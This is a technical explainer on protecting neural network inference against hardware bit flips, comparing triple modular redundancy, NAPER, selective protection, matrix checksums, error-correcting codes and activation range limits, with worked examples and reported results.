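Eight percentage points is a large loss of accuracy compared with what hardware faults normally cause. Suppose a corrupted network guesses at random and is right 1 per cent of the time. The unprotected network would have to be corrupted for about 11 per cent of its working life before its average accuracy fell to 67 per cent. The example network with 10 million weights in low Earth orbit has a flip in the top bit of a weight about once every 200 days. If the satellite reloads the weights daily, each such flip lasts half a day on average, so the network is corrupted about 0.25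 per cent of the time. The larger network without copies therefore has clearly better average accuracy. Average accuracy is not a sufficient measure for a collision-avoidance system, though, because half a day of unnoticed wrong answers could be disastrous.

The loss also depends on the task. Triplicating a smaller network loses little accuracy when a larger network would be only slightly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten categories, TMR reached 91.7 per cent accuracy at the shortest deadline and 93.3 per cent with 500 milliseconds, enough time for the largest network available.

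### How NAPER finds and repairs a corrupted weight

NAPER replaces the three identical copies with two networks that have the same structure but different weights, because their training started from different random values. Normally, the device runs both and averages their scores. The two networks make partly different mistakes, so the average is more accurate than either network alone.

Two different networks cannot check each other's weights directly. NAPER therefore stores a third set of numbers, the sum of each weight in the first network and the corresponding weight in the second. It also stores a checksum for each layer of each network, which is the total of all the weights in that layer. In this invented example, a layer has only two weights:

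| | First weight | Second weight | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 40 | −15 | 25 |
| Network 2 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Stored sums | 52 | 15 | |

Suppose a particle flips the sign bit of the 40, which becomes −88 in an 8-bit integer. Before using the layer, the device adds the corresponding weights and gets −88 + 12 = −76 instead of the stored 52. The mismatch reveals an error but not its location, so the device then calculates the checksums. Network 2 still gives 42, but network 1 gives −103 instead of 25, so the fault is in network 1. The device restores the weight by subtracting network 2's weight from the stored sum, 52 − 12 = 40. If both checksums had been correct, NAPER would have treated the stored sum as wrong and recalculated it.

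A scheduler sets when this work runs. After it finds a fault, it stops inference on the damaged network but keeps checking that network's remaining layers for other faults. The healthy network alone produces the output. The scheduler then repairs the damaged network in the time left before the next image arrives, in several pieces if necessary. When there are no faults, it adds the second network only if doing so improves accuracy and both networks are expected to finish in time, based on the worst running times measured so far.

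### What NAPER gains and what it leaves unprotected

With the ResNets, NAPER was about 40 per cent faster than TMR, with or without bit flips. Most of the difference came from checking the weights, which took up to 20 times as long as repairing them. TMR needed two comparisons to check its copies, while NAPER needed only one to check both of its networks.

In a simulated video system with four images per second, the researchers corrupted the weights at five random moments over 50 images. Neither TMR nor NAPER missed a deadline, but NAPER's accuracy dipped when only one of its networks was available.

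No larger version of MobileNetV3 would fit the device, so every scheme used the same network or two differently trained versions of it. NAPER classified 64.3 per cent of the CIFAR-100 images correctly, compared with 57.1 per cent for TMR, and took half as long. This accuracy gain came entirely from averaging two different networks.

A simpler scheme, which used a single network with a checksum for each layer and kept an uncorrupted copy of the weights on disk, was just as fast in the same test. With the ResNets, it used less than 2 per cent more memory than an unprotected network, compared with about 200 per cent more for both TMR and NAPER. It lacked NAPER's accuracy gain and had no second network to produce outputs during repairs. It also missed some deadlines because loading weights from disk was slow. It may still be the better choice for a device that can tolerate an occasional late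 output.

NAPER's speed advantage also depends on how often a device checks its weights. The tests checked them during every inference. On recent chips at ground level, the example network has about one flipped weight bit every 95 years, so an hourly check would usually be enough. Checking time would then hardly matter for either NAPER or TMR.

The method has several further limits:

- It protects only stored weights. It does not detect faults in the arithmetic circuits, the program or the activations, all of which copies on separate hardware can cover.
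- It can repair a layer only if the faults lie in one of the two networks or in the stored sums. At the highest error rate in the tests, one bit in 100,000, a layer with 36,864 weights of 32 bits would have about 12 flips in each of the three sets if the flips were spread evenly. Subtraction could not restore the weights. Three identical copies could still be repaired by voting on each bit, because two flips would rarely hit the same bit.
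- Two flips whose effects cancel in a checksum would mislead it. NAPER would blame the stored sum and recalculate it from the corrupted weights, which would hide the fault from later checks.
- Subtraction restores integer weights exactly, but rounding can leave small differences in floating-point weights.
- Its deadlines are soft, meaning that the system can tolerate an occasional late answer. The scheduler relies on the longest running times observed in tests, which do not prove that a longer one is impossible.

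### When plain copies are the cheaper choice

NAPER needs a second trained network, which takes training data and time to train and test. Identical copies don't need that data or time. The owner of a network that has already passed a long safety assessment can replicate it without changing any weights, and the copies will give the same answers as the original when the hardware works.

Replication also requires less knowledge about the network. Gao and colleagues, who propose an alternative to TMR, acknowledge that TMR can protect almost any module because it does not depend on the logic inside. A designer who triplicates a network need not know which layers are sensitive, which bits matter or how an error spreads. The protection assumes that faults rarely strike two copies together, but it allows for a fault that flips several bits or hits something other than a weight. The same hardware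 and voter can stay in use after the network is updated, whereas a scheme tuned to the old weights may need a new analysis.

These advantages matter most when each copy needs little computation. The small traffic-sign network needs 1.9 million multiply-add operations per image, or about 3.8 million operations counting multiplications and additions separately. The STM32N6's accelerator can perform up to 600 billion operations per second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, three runs in turn would take about 2 of the 33 milliseconds between images. Three separate sets of weights would fit in the chip's working memory, so voting could also mask a flipped weight in one of them.

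Designers do triplicate small networks. Tedeschi and colleagues cite ECON-T, a chip with a neural network that compresses data from a particle detector at CERN. The chip stores the network's weights in triplicated, self-correcting circuits. In the fast data paths, where errors are short-lived, it triplicates only the registers.

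## Is it enough to copy only the critical parts?

Full triplication suits small networks, but many are too large for it. Faults do much more damage in some layers, neurons and weights than in others, so a designer can copy only the parts whose corruption is most likely to change the answer. Engineers call this selective protection.

### Choosing parts within a budget

The usual procedure has four steps:

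1. Give each part a criticality score, an estimate of the damage its corruption would do. A part can be a weight, a neuron, a layer or a filter, the small set of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image.
2. Rank the parts by score, or by score relative to the cost of copying them.
3. Copy parts from the top of the list until the budget runs out.
4. Inject faults into the protected network and count how many still change the answer.

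*R2F* (2021), a framework for retraining networks that run on faulty processors, treats the choice of which layers to triplicate as an optimisation problem. The designer looks for the set that gives the highest accuracy under faults while keeping the added computation below a limit.

Take an invented network with four layers, in which a harmful fault is one that changes the label:

| Layer | Share of computation | Share of harmful faults | Added computation if triplicated |
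|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| B | 40% | 30% | 80% |
| C | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| D | 20% | 20% | 40% |

Triplicating everything adds 200 per cent overhead. With a budget of 60 per cent, the best choice is A and D, which together account for 60 per cent of the harmful faults. B accounts for more of them than D but adds too much overhead to fit. With a budget of 100 per cent, choosing layers in order of harm per unit of overhead still selects A and D first, which leaves no room for B, although A and B would fit and would cover 70 per cent of the harmful faults. A designer can check all 16 combinations of four layers. Following the ranking is more practical for thousands of filters, and each filter is so small that little of the budget goes unused.

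When only the critical layers are copied, most of the remaining failures come from the other layers. Suppose the unprotected network fails in 10,000 of every million missions. With A and D triplicated and perfect voters, B and C still cause 4,000 failures, while A and D cause only about 100. Triplicating enough of the network to cover 90 per cent of the harmful faults would leave about 1,200 failures, compared with 298 for full triplication.

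### Ways to score a part

Fault injection is the most direct way to find the critical parts. In *Optimizing Selective Protection for CNN Resilience*, Mahmoud, Hari and colleagues applied it to feature maps, the grids of activations that single filters produce. They multiplied the chance that a fault arises in a map by the chance that such a fault changes the label. They estimated the first as the map's share of all multiply-add operations and the second by flipping bits.

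Counting changed labels is slow because most flips change none. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore measure the average change in cross-entropy loss, which for a classifier is the negative logarithm of its confidence in the right label:

ΔLoss = (1/N) Σ |L₀ − Lᵢ|

L₀ is the loss without a fault, Lᵢ is the loss with the i-th injected fault, and N is the number of injections. In the paper's example, a fault lowers the confidence in "car" from 83 to 58 per cent, which raises the loss from 0.18 to 0.54. The label is still "car", so this fault would not appear in a count of wrong labels, but ΔLoss includes the change of 0.36.

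Gradients are cheaper. A gradient states how much the loss changes when one value changes slightly, and training software already calculates it. Baek, Chen and colleagues, in *FT-DeepNets*, score an activation o by averaging this quantity over a set of images, where E is the loss:

s = ½ o² (∂E/∂o)²

Setting an activation o to zero would change the loss by roughly o × ∂E/∂o, and the score is proportional to the square of that estimate. An activation of 2 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.02. An activation of 0.1 with a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.00125, a sixteenth as much.

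In *Smart Redundancy Schemes for ANNs against Fault Attacks*, Köylü, Hamdioui and Taouil (2022) use gradients to give each weight two scores. They calculate how much a training step would change the weight for each of 1,000 images. One score is the sum of the sizes of these changes, and the other is their variance.

Explanation methods trace an output back to the inputs and connections that produced it. Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025), in *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, use layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with a relevance value at the output and passes it backwards in proportion to each input's contribution:

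Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j, and zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i, which is its activation multiplied by the connecting weight. If neuron j has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contribute 0.4 and 0.1, the inputs receive relevances of 8 and 2. Repeating this through all the layers shows which weights carry the most relevance.

Other scores are even easier to compute. *Selective Hardening of Critical Neurons in Deep Neural Networks* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2022) ranks neurons by the average size of their outputs, both overall and for each class separately, so that a neuron important for only one class can move up the list. *On the Modular Redundancy of Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) adds up the weights attached to a neuron, which requires no images.

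Mahmoud and colleagues compared six quick scores from earlier work, including some based on gradients, with their fault injection results and found none accurate enough. One reason may be that many quick scores estimate the harm of losing a part. An activation that is normally zero scores zero under both formulas above and under the ranking by average output, but a flipped bit could turn it into a large number, a danger that fault injection can reveal.

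### What the experiments found

Some of these studies triplicate the chosen parts, while others duplicate them. Li and colleagues' *D2NN* framework duplicates selected neurons to form two overlapping networks and compares their outputs. Further training makes a fault in an uncopied neuron affect the two networks differently, so the comparison may reveal it too.

| Study | Networks and data | Injected faults | Protection and added cost | Result |
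|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soroush and colleagues | AlexNet on handwritten digits, VGG16 on small photographs | One exponent bit in 32-bit weights | Top 1% of weights in threes, 2% more weight storage | AlexNet's accuracy fell by at most 2% |
| Ruospo and colleagues | Two ResNets and two DenseNets on small photographs | Neurons set to zero, or to random values in one network | Top 5% of neurons in threes, 0.01 to 23% more memory | DenseNet-161 stayed above 80% accuracy with the 8% most critical neurons hit |
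| Li and colleagues | Digit and photograph classifiers | One random bit in one parameter | An adjustable share of neurons in pairs | Almost no missed faults, without copying every neuron |
| Baek and colleagues | SSD-MobileNet object detector on thermal images | 1% of weights and 1% of activations set to zero | Half the filters in pairs, 16 or 42% fewer images per second | Detection score of 0.36 or 0.37, against 0.26 unprotected and 0.49 without faults |
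| Köylü and colleagues | Three classifiers on ImageNet photographs | 1, 5 or 10 corrupted weights or biases | 30% of neurons in pairs | With one fault in AlexNet, 3 undetected wrong labels per 1,000 images |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Seven classifiers on ImageNet photographs | One bit in an 8-bit activation | Feature maps in pairs, 62% more operations on average | Detected 90% of harmful faults |

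Soroush and colleagues report the lowest memory overhead, but they flipped only the second-highest exponent bit, which shrinks most weights almost to zero, and did not test the more dangerous highest bit. Their published procedure also injects flips into the critical weights, which it has just triplicated, so it provides little evidence about the other 99 per cent. In a separate comparison with random faults, they kept the accuracy loss to 5 per cent at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴. They report a memory overhead of 1 per cent for this, although two extra copies of 1 per cent of the weights take 2 per cent. Choosing the weights to copy by size instead took 21 per cent more memory for AlexNet and 16 per cent for VGG16.

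Ruospo and colleagues offset the copies they added by removing an equal number of the least critical neurons. The number of operations rose by at most 0.12 per cent and sometimes fell. In DenseNet-161, most of the added work came from critical neurons in the first layer, which have three input channels and need 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 multiply-add operations each. Many of the removed neurons were in deeper layers, where one neuron can need more than 18,000. ResNet-20, the smallest network, needed 23 per cent more memory and could lose only about 5 per cent of its neurons before accuracy fell, compared with 15 per cent for DenseNet-161.

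Their tests assume that at least two of the three copies of a neuron work. A permanent defect in an arithmetic unit that computes all three would break this assumption, so the software would need to assign the copies to different units.

Baek and colleagues average the two copies instead of voting. If a weight of 0.5 becomes zero, averaging it with the intact copy gives 0.25, so half the error remains. Halving would not help against the huge errors that a flipped exponent bit can cause. Their error rate of 1 per cent is also extreme, since it means 100,000 wrong weights out of 10 million.

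In the same study, speed depended heavily on what was copied. On NVIDIA's Xavier board, averaging duplicated weights before each calculation added about 1 per cent to SSD-MobileNet's running time and 6.4 MB to its memory use. Computing duplicate feature maps as well added 40 per cent and 16.8 MB, but reduced errors in the activations.

Comparisons with *D2NN* give mixed results. In tests by Köylü and colleagues, their variance score missed 3 wrong labels per 1,000 images after one fault in AlexNet, while two variants of *D2NN* missed 5 and 13. In a VGG network, the variance score missed 7, and the *D2NN* variants missed 3 and 7. Baek and colleagues also report better accuracy than *D2NN*, but they rebuilt *D2NN* to average the two networks' outputs, so their comparison does not measure how well the original detects faults.

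More faults can make detection easier. If 30 per cent of the weights have copies and ten flips land at random, the chance that all ten miss the protected weights is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. This helps explain why most methods in the tests by Köylü and colleagues missed almost nothing in AlexNet when five or ten faults were spread over the whole network. The single-fault results are more relevant to natural faults, which usually arrive one at a time.

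Mahmoud and colleagues found that the extra computation needed to detect harmful faults differed greatly between networks. Detecting 90 per cent of them in SqueezeNet took 29 per cent more operations. Detecting almost 98 per cent in MobileNet took 64 per cent more, but covering the last 2 per cent would have meant duplicating nearly all the remaining operations.

They also tried repeating the whole inference when the two highest confidences were close, since a small error can then change the label. This covered 90 per cent of harmful faults with 17 per cent more inferences on average. Combining this with duplicated feature maps covered 99.78 per cent with about 48 per cent more operations. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the duplicated maps slowed the graphics processor by only 1.6 per cent on average, because it had idle units. That figure excludes the repeated inferences and the time spent recomputing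 after a mismatch.

On a reconfigurable chip, a designer can triplicate the circuit for one layer and leave the others single. If that layer takes up 10 per cent of the logic, triplicating it would add about 23 per cent at the ratio Krcma and colleagues measured for one neuron, slightly more than the 20 per cent that two extra copies alone would add. Soroush and colleagues cite an accelerator with selective triplication that had an overhead of 56 per cent, which they attribute to choosing parts too coarsely.

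### Low-precision copies and small checkers

A copy can also need fewer resources if it is less precise. *Approximated Triple Modular Redundancy of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Residual Quantization* (Saikawa and Tomioka, 2024) pairs an 8-bit convolutional layer with two copies that use 3 to 7 bits. The copies never match the original exactly, so the system calculates the average difference between the original's output and each copy's output. If both differences exceed a threshold, the system treats the original as faulty and uses a copy's output. If only one does, it treats that copy as faulty and keeps the original's output.

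With 4-bit copies, each weight takes 16 bits instead of the 24 needed for ordinary triplication. Saikawa and Tomioka tested this on ResNet-20, which classifies small photographs with 91.8 per cent accuracy, by flipping bits in the outputs of one layer at a time. When 4-bit copies replaced a badly corrupted first layer, accuracy was only about 2 per cent below normal. Three-bit copies were too crude for that layer but worked in some later ones.

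Storing each weight's rounding error as a second 4-bit number restored full accuracy in the first layer. But each copy then needs 8 bits per weight, as many as the original. Because the method splits the inputs in the same way, it also needs four low-precision convolutions instead of one.

The averaging makes small faults hard to detect. In a layer with 16,384 8-bit outputs, a single bit flip changes the average by at most 128/16,384, or less than a hundredth of a step. The copies' ordinary rounding errors would hide a change that small. In the first layer of ResNet-20, detection with 4-bit copies became nearly perfect only when the probability of a flip reached 11 per cent. The method is therefore better at detecting a broken circuit than an isolated particle strike.

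*Reducing the cost of n modular redundancy for neural networks* (Bose, Buyuktosunoglu and colleagues, 2023), an IBM patent filed in 2017 (US 11,599,795), describes a scheme that replaces the copy with a much smaller checker network. The checker takes at most about a tenth of the computing time or chip area. During training, the system records how closely the checker's answers follow those of the main network. If this relationship later changes, the hardware may be faulty, and the device can report the problem or repeat the calculation.

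For a numerical task, the checker might produce one correct digit where the main network produces ten, so a disagreement in the first digit is suspicious. For classification, Bose and colleagues give the example of two networks that normally disagree 5 per cent of the time, so a single disagreement means little. Over 1,000 independent inputs, healthy networks would disagree about 50 times, give or take 7, so 100 disagreements would be a strong sign of trouble. Counting disagreements could reveal a lasting fault, such as a corrupted weight, but it would rarely identify a single wrong answer. A change in the inputs, such as nightfall, could also raise the disagreement rate. *DeepDyve* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) developed the idea of a small checker network further.

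The patent also covers copying only the critical neurons. The system finds these neurons during training, splits each into two or more copies, and combines the copies' outputs by average, median or majority vote. It can also repeat the calculation until the copies agree.

### Protecting one decision

Doran and Veljanovska accept an earlier conclusion that running only some layers redundantly cannot guarantee a correct result. They choose what to protect based on how much each decision matters. A car must recognise a stop sign reliably, but a mistake about a parking sign matters less. Their hybrid network therefore uses the duplicated multiplications described earlier only in the first layer of AlexNet, and sends that layer's output along two paths.

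One path leads through the rest of the network, which is unprotected. The other leads to a conventional program that checks the sign's shape by measuring the distance from the centre of the outline to its edge, all the way round. An octagon produces eight peaks, which the program converts into a short string of letters and compares with a stored one. The system accepts the network's answer of "stop" only if the program finds an octagon.

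The shape program needs clear edges, so Doran and Veljanovska replaced one of the first layer's 96 filters with a standard edge detector. Replacing the first filter made no substantial difference to accuracy. When they replaced each of the 96 filters in turn, the network's confidence in stop signs varied widely, so the choice of which filter to replace needs testing.

The shape test can catch some model errors as well as hardware faults, because a round sign that the network misreads as "stop" fails it. It does not stop a fault in a later layer from making the network label a real stop sign as a speed limit. To catch that error, the system would need another rule, such as braking whenever it finds an octagon with a different label. The experiments do not show whether the design is fast enough. The first layer took 649 seconds in unoptimised Python, compared with 0.05 seconds in optimised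 software without duplication.

### Do the rankings hold in use?

A ranking depends on the images used to calculate it. Mahmoud and colleagues ranked feature maps on 40,000 images and checked the result on 10,000 others, where the protection covered almost exactly the predicted share of faults. Köylü and colleagues also checked theirs on separate images. But in both studies the two sets came from the same photograph collection, so neither study tested fog, darkness or a different camera. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) points out that easier tasks tolerate more faults, so protecting every input equally is wasteful.

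Soroush and colleagues criticise other scores for depending on input data, but the relevance formula depends on it too, because it contains activations, which change with every image. Weight sums can be calculated without any images, but they don't account for how often a neuron is active or what later layers do with its output.

Rankings may be less sensitive to the number format. Mahmoud and colleagues compared single-bit flips in 8-bit activations, random 8-bit values and random floating-point values in AlexNet. The total vulnerability scores were 0.0062, 0.0116 and 0.0155, respectively, but each feature map's share of the total hardly changed. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one network, and every test corrupted a single activation at a time. The floating-point values also stayed within the range seen in normal use, which excluded the largest errors.

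A ranking for activations may not apply to weights. When Baek and colleagues set 10 per cent of SSD-MobileNet's activations to zero, its accuracy fell from 67.5 to about 62 per cent. Setting 10 per cent of its weights to zero reduced its accuracy to zero. The accuracy of SSD-VGG, a larger detector, stayed at its normal 77 per cent in both cases.

*A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026) models particle strikes as flipping runs of neighbouring bits, with a third of strikes flipping more than one bit. A single strike could therefore corrupt several copies of a critical weight if they are stored side by side, so the copies need the same physical separation as triplicated circuits.

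Some scores also leave the final layer poorly protected, and no later layer can mask an error there. Köylü and colleagues injected ten faults into AlexNet's last layer alone. The two *D2NN* variants missed 28 and 24 wrong labels per 1,000 images, and the score based on summed weight changes missed 29. The variance score missed only one, although it used the same gradients and the same amount of copying. Designers should therefore test the last layer separately.

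Finding the critical parts also takes computing time. Mahmoud and colleagues used 855 million injections to produce reference rankings for seven networks. For ResNet50, which has 26,560 feature maps, ΔLoss came within 1 per cent of the reference ranking after about 10 million injections, compared with 95 million when counting wrong labels. A server can do this work before deployment, so the device does not have to, but retraining the network may mean repeating it.

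The resulting ranking can guide other kinds of protection. *SANAI* (2026) uses such a ranking to place parity bits. It protects only the high-order bits of the most fragile parts and stores the parity bits inside weights that tolerate errors, so it needs no extra memory.

The same measurements can also help a designer choose a network before copying any of it. Mahmoud and colleagues found that ResNet50 was about 164 times less vulnerable than AlexNet on the same task, as measured by ΔLoss. In 8-bit form, ResNet50 was also more accurate, at 76 per cent compared with 56.

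## Can cheaper checks replace the extra copies?

Even selective copying repeats part of the network's work. A check can take far less computation than the work it tests, but most checks cover only some kinds of fault. *Repair Brain Damage* (2026) gives a formula for the output of a layer on faulty hardware:

y = (H + E)x + e

H is the matrix of correct weights and x is the input. E stands for errors in the stored weights and e for errors in the arithmetic. The formula leaves out faults in the control logic.

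### Checksums in matrix multiplication

Algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT) adds checksums to the matrix multiplications that make up most of a network's work. Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced it in 1984. Suppose a layer multiplies a matrix of inputs, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a matrix of weights, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The device adds a row to the inputs that holds the sum of each column, (4, 6). It also adds a column to the weights that holds the sum of each row, 11 and 15. Multiplying the enlarged matrices gives the four ordinary results and their checksums:

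| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Row checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Column checksum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

If a bit flip turns the 50 into 54, row 2 adds up to 97 instead of 93, and column 2 adds up to 76 instead of 72. The wrong entry is where that row and column cross. It is 4 too large, so the device subtracts 4. Several wrong entries are harder to locate, and the check misses errors that cancel out in the sums.

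The checksums must come from correct data. Suppose the weight 8 has already become 0 when the device adds up the rows of weights. The row sums are then 11 and 7, and the results are (19, 6) and (43, 18), with row checksums of 25 and 61. Every row and column adds up, although two of the four results are wrong. For this reason, Cano-Páez and colleagues warn that ABFT does not necessarily protect against errors in weights. If the device had stored the sums 11 and 15 while the weights were still correct, the row checksums would be 41 and 93. These would not match the results, whose rows add up to 25 and 61, so the device would detect the fault.

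For two matrices of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers, the main calculation takes a billion multiplications and the checks only a few million operations.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

Rounding affects checksums as it does voting. Integer sums normally match exactly, but floating-point sums calculated in two ways can differ even when the hardware is working correctly. A floating-point check therefore needs a tolerance, and it misses errors smaller than that tolerance.

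Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, explains why the classical tolerance fails for the short number formats that networks use. This tolerance equals Ku, where K is the number of products in each sum and u is the relative size of a rounding error. The theory behind it requires Ku to be at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 products, Ku is about 0.0005 in 32-bit format but about 32 in bfloat16.

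Khosla instead measured the disagreements in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices on a graphics processor. The resulting tolerance should give about one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped single bits in finished bfloat16 results:

| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper four fraction bits | 10 of 200 |
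| Lowest three fraction bits | 0 of 200 |

The matrices held random numbers between −1 and 1, so a typical result had a magnitude of about 21. The check tolerated errors of up to about 13, more than half that magnitude. Many of the missed errors would probably be harmless. But Khosla also cites a study of 15 faulty data-centre machines in which a 32-bit checksum test missed the silent data corruption on 14.

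The checksum comparison must handle infinite and invalid values. Some exponent flips produced such checksums, and Khosla's first analysis program counted these cases as passes because an ordinary "greater than" test did not flag them.

### Checksums for transformers

In transformers, the networks behind language models, attention layers score how relevant every other item in a sequence is to each item. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses the weights to average a set of value vectors. Ordinary ABFT checks each matrix multiplication separately but does not check the softmax between them.

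*Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) proposes a single check called Flash-ABFT. The accelerator adds up the entries of each value vector and averages these sums with the same softmax weights it uses to average the vectors. For example, the value vectors (1, 3) and (5, 7) have sums 4 and 12. With softmax weights 0.25 and 0.75, the output is (4, 6). Its entries add up to 10, which matches the weighted average of the sums.

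In simulations with random single bit flips, the check detected 97 to 99 per cent of the faults and missed at most 0.5 per cent. The remaining 0.6 to 2.7 per cent were false alarms. The checker increased the accelerator's area by up to 5.3 per cent and its energy use by less than 1.9 per cent, not counting memory. However, the check can miss a fault that corrupts the softmax weights before both calculations use them. If a fault swaps the two weights in the example, the output becomes (2, 4), which adds up to 6, and the average of the sums is also 6, so the check finds no error.

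*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) notes that checking every multiplication in a practical language model takes considerable engineering work. The paper checks only the multiplications whose output is no larger than their input, and relies on the model's tolerance of errors in the rest.

### Checks on a microcontroller

Small devices usually process one image at a time, so a fully connected layer multiplies its weights by a single column of inputs. Summing the weights for a checksum then takes about as much work as computing the layer itself. In *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues found that full checksums at least double the running time of these layers.

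They solve this by calculating the weight sums before deployment and storing them with the network. Checking a layer with n inputs and m outputs then takes only m + n extra multiply-add operations. In the small traffic-sign network described earlier, the layer that reduces 2,048 values to 128 needs 262,144 multiply-add operations, and its check would need 2,176, or 0.8 per cent more.

The checksums cover only the sums of products. After that, each layer adds constants, converts the result back to 8 bits and applies its activation function. Sharif and colleagues perform these short steps twice and compare the results. They also add two checks on the program's control flow:

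- A flag starts at 0 and changes to 1 only when the layer has finished. If the program leaves the layer early, the flag is still 0.
- The program adds up the memory positions where it stores its outputs. A wrong total reveals a skipped or misplaced output.

Researchers tested four standard networks for microcontrollers, which recognise spoken commands, video content, images and unusual machine behaviour. For each network, they simulated 200,000 random bit flips in the processor's registers.

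| | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14 to 36% | 0.03 to 0.19% |
| Added running time | – | 10.5 to 24.6% |
| Added memory | – | less than 5% |

A lighter version for the three classifiers allowed more changes in the scores but almost no more wrong labels, and increased running time by only 6 to 13 per cent. These tests flipped bits only in registers, so they did not measure protection against corrupted weights in memory.

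### Error-correcting codes for weights

An error-correcting code (ECC) protects stored bits whatever their meaning. A Hamming code, the classic example, stores four data bits and three check bits in positions numbered 1 to 7. In binary, these numbers run from 001 to 111. Each check covers the positions with a 1 in a particular binary digit:

- Last digit: positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- Middle digit: positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
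- First digit: positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The device chooses the check bits so that every group contains an even number of 1s. If the bit in position 6 flips, the first-digit and middle-digit groups become odd, while the last-digit group stays even. Writing 1 for odd and 0 for even gives 110, which is 6 in binary, so the device flips the bit in position 6 back.

Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits. The usual code for computer memory adds 8 check bits to 64 data bits, or 12.5 per cent more storage. It corrects any single flipped bit in a word and detects any two. For MobileNet v2, with 4.13 MB of weights, the check bits take about 0.5 MB, compared with more than 8 MB for two extra copies.

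Independent flips rarely hit the same word. In the earlier example of 10 million weights in low Earth orbit, about 80 bits would flip in five years. Even without repairs, the chance that any two land in the same 64-bit word is about 0.3 per cent. A single particle that flips several neighbouring bits is a greater danger. ECC for weights also doesn't protect against arithmetic errors.

*In-Place Zero-Space Memory Protection for CNN* (Guan, Ning and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to store the check bits without extra memory. In all nine 8-bit networks examined, more than 99 per cent of the weights lay between −64 and 63. The first two bits of such a weight are always equal; for example, 20 is 00010100 and −20 is 11101100. The second bit can therefore hold a check bit, and the decoder restores the original bit by copying the first. Retraining ensures that only the last of every eight weights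 can lie outside this range, so the other seven can hold one check bit each.

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy ResNet-18 lost in the tests. The parity method adds one bit to each weight and sets the weight to zero if it detects an error.

| Protection | Added storage | Loss at a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴ | Loss at 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 4.4 | 73.0 |
| Parity, then zero | 12.5% | 0.6 | 4.4 |
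| Standard ECC | 12.5% | 0.0 | 2.8 |
| Hidden ECC | 0% | −0.1 | 3.0 |

Hidden ECC protects as well as the standard code but needs retraining and a small change to the decoding circuit. Cano-Páez and colleagues object to such schemes because a designer could have removed the little-used bits to save memory instead. In *SANAI*, the full set of hidden check bits for three small language models took up 3.5 to 4 bits of each weight in 17 to 32 tolerant layers.

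A device without ECC hardware can decode error-correcting codes in software. In *Dependability analysis of neural networks implemented in Arduino*, Gracia-Morán, Ruiz and colleagues (2025) tested this on a small robot whose network had five neurons in its middle layer. They flipped every bit of every weight in turn, then groups of up to eight neighbouring bits. All the codes prevented every failure from a single flip or two neighbouring flips, except an 8-bit code that fully protects only the top four bits. Three neighbouring flips caused some failures with every code.

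Decoding made the 32-bit network more than five times slower but slowed the 8-bit network by only 22 to 26 per cent. Even the slowest version took 14 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a robot whose motors take about 750 milliseconds to respond.

### Finding and repairing a wrong neuron

In *Maintaining Sanity*, Jung, So and colleagues (2024) combine layer checksums with the grouping used in Hamming codes. They give each layer an extra neuron whose weights are the negative sum of all the others, so the layer's outputs should add up to zero. Further neurons do the same for groups of outputs. If output 6 of 7 is wrong, the groups that contain it no longer add up to zero, and the pattern of failed groups is again 110. The device can then recalculate the output and its weights from the others. A layer with seven outputs needs four extra neurons, and one with 128 needs nine.

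These checksums cannot detect an error in the values that enter a layer. The method therefore runs the whole network on two copies of the input, compares the checksums after each main layer and returns to the last correct layer if they differ. In tests on four networks, it corrected at least 99.6 per cent of the injected faults that would have changed the label, both in weights and in layer inputs. The tests flipped only exponent bits in 32-bit numbers.

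The paper's method added 135 per cent to the unprotected running time, while TMR added 187 per cent. The overhead of "about 72%" in the abstract is the first figure as a share of the second. The method's main saving is memory, since it needs only 0.5 to 9 per cent more parameters, compared with 200 per cent more for TMR.

A simpler method in the same tests used only the total checksum, which detects faults but cannot repair them. It found at least 99.6 per cent of the harmful weight faults and 86 to 98 per cent of the harmful input faults. It added 5 to 7 per cent to the running time of the three larger networks. A device that can reload its weights and repeat an inference may therefore not need the full method.

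### Limits on activations

Range limits cap the extreme activations that a flipped exponent bit can cause. Before deployment, the designer runs the network on many ordinary images and records the highest activation in each layer. If the highest value in a layer is 12, the device later reduces any larger activation there to 12. The activation may still be wrong, but it no longer overwhelms all the others.

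Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, built range limits into the activation functions to protect against faults in weight memory. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced a similar method called Ranger. Ranger reduced the rate of silent data corruption from 14.92 to 0.44 per cent in image classifiers and from 23.76 to 2.49 per cent in driving networks. It repeated no calculations and added about 0.5 per cent to the running time.

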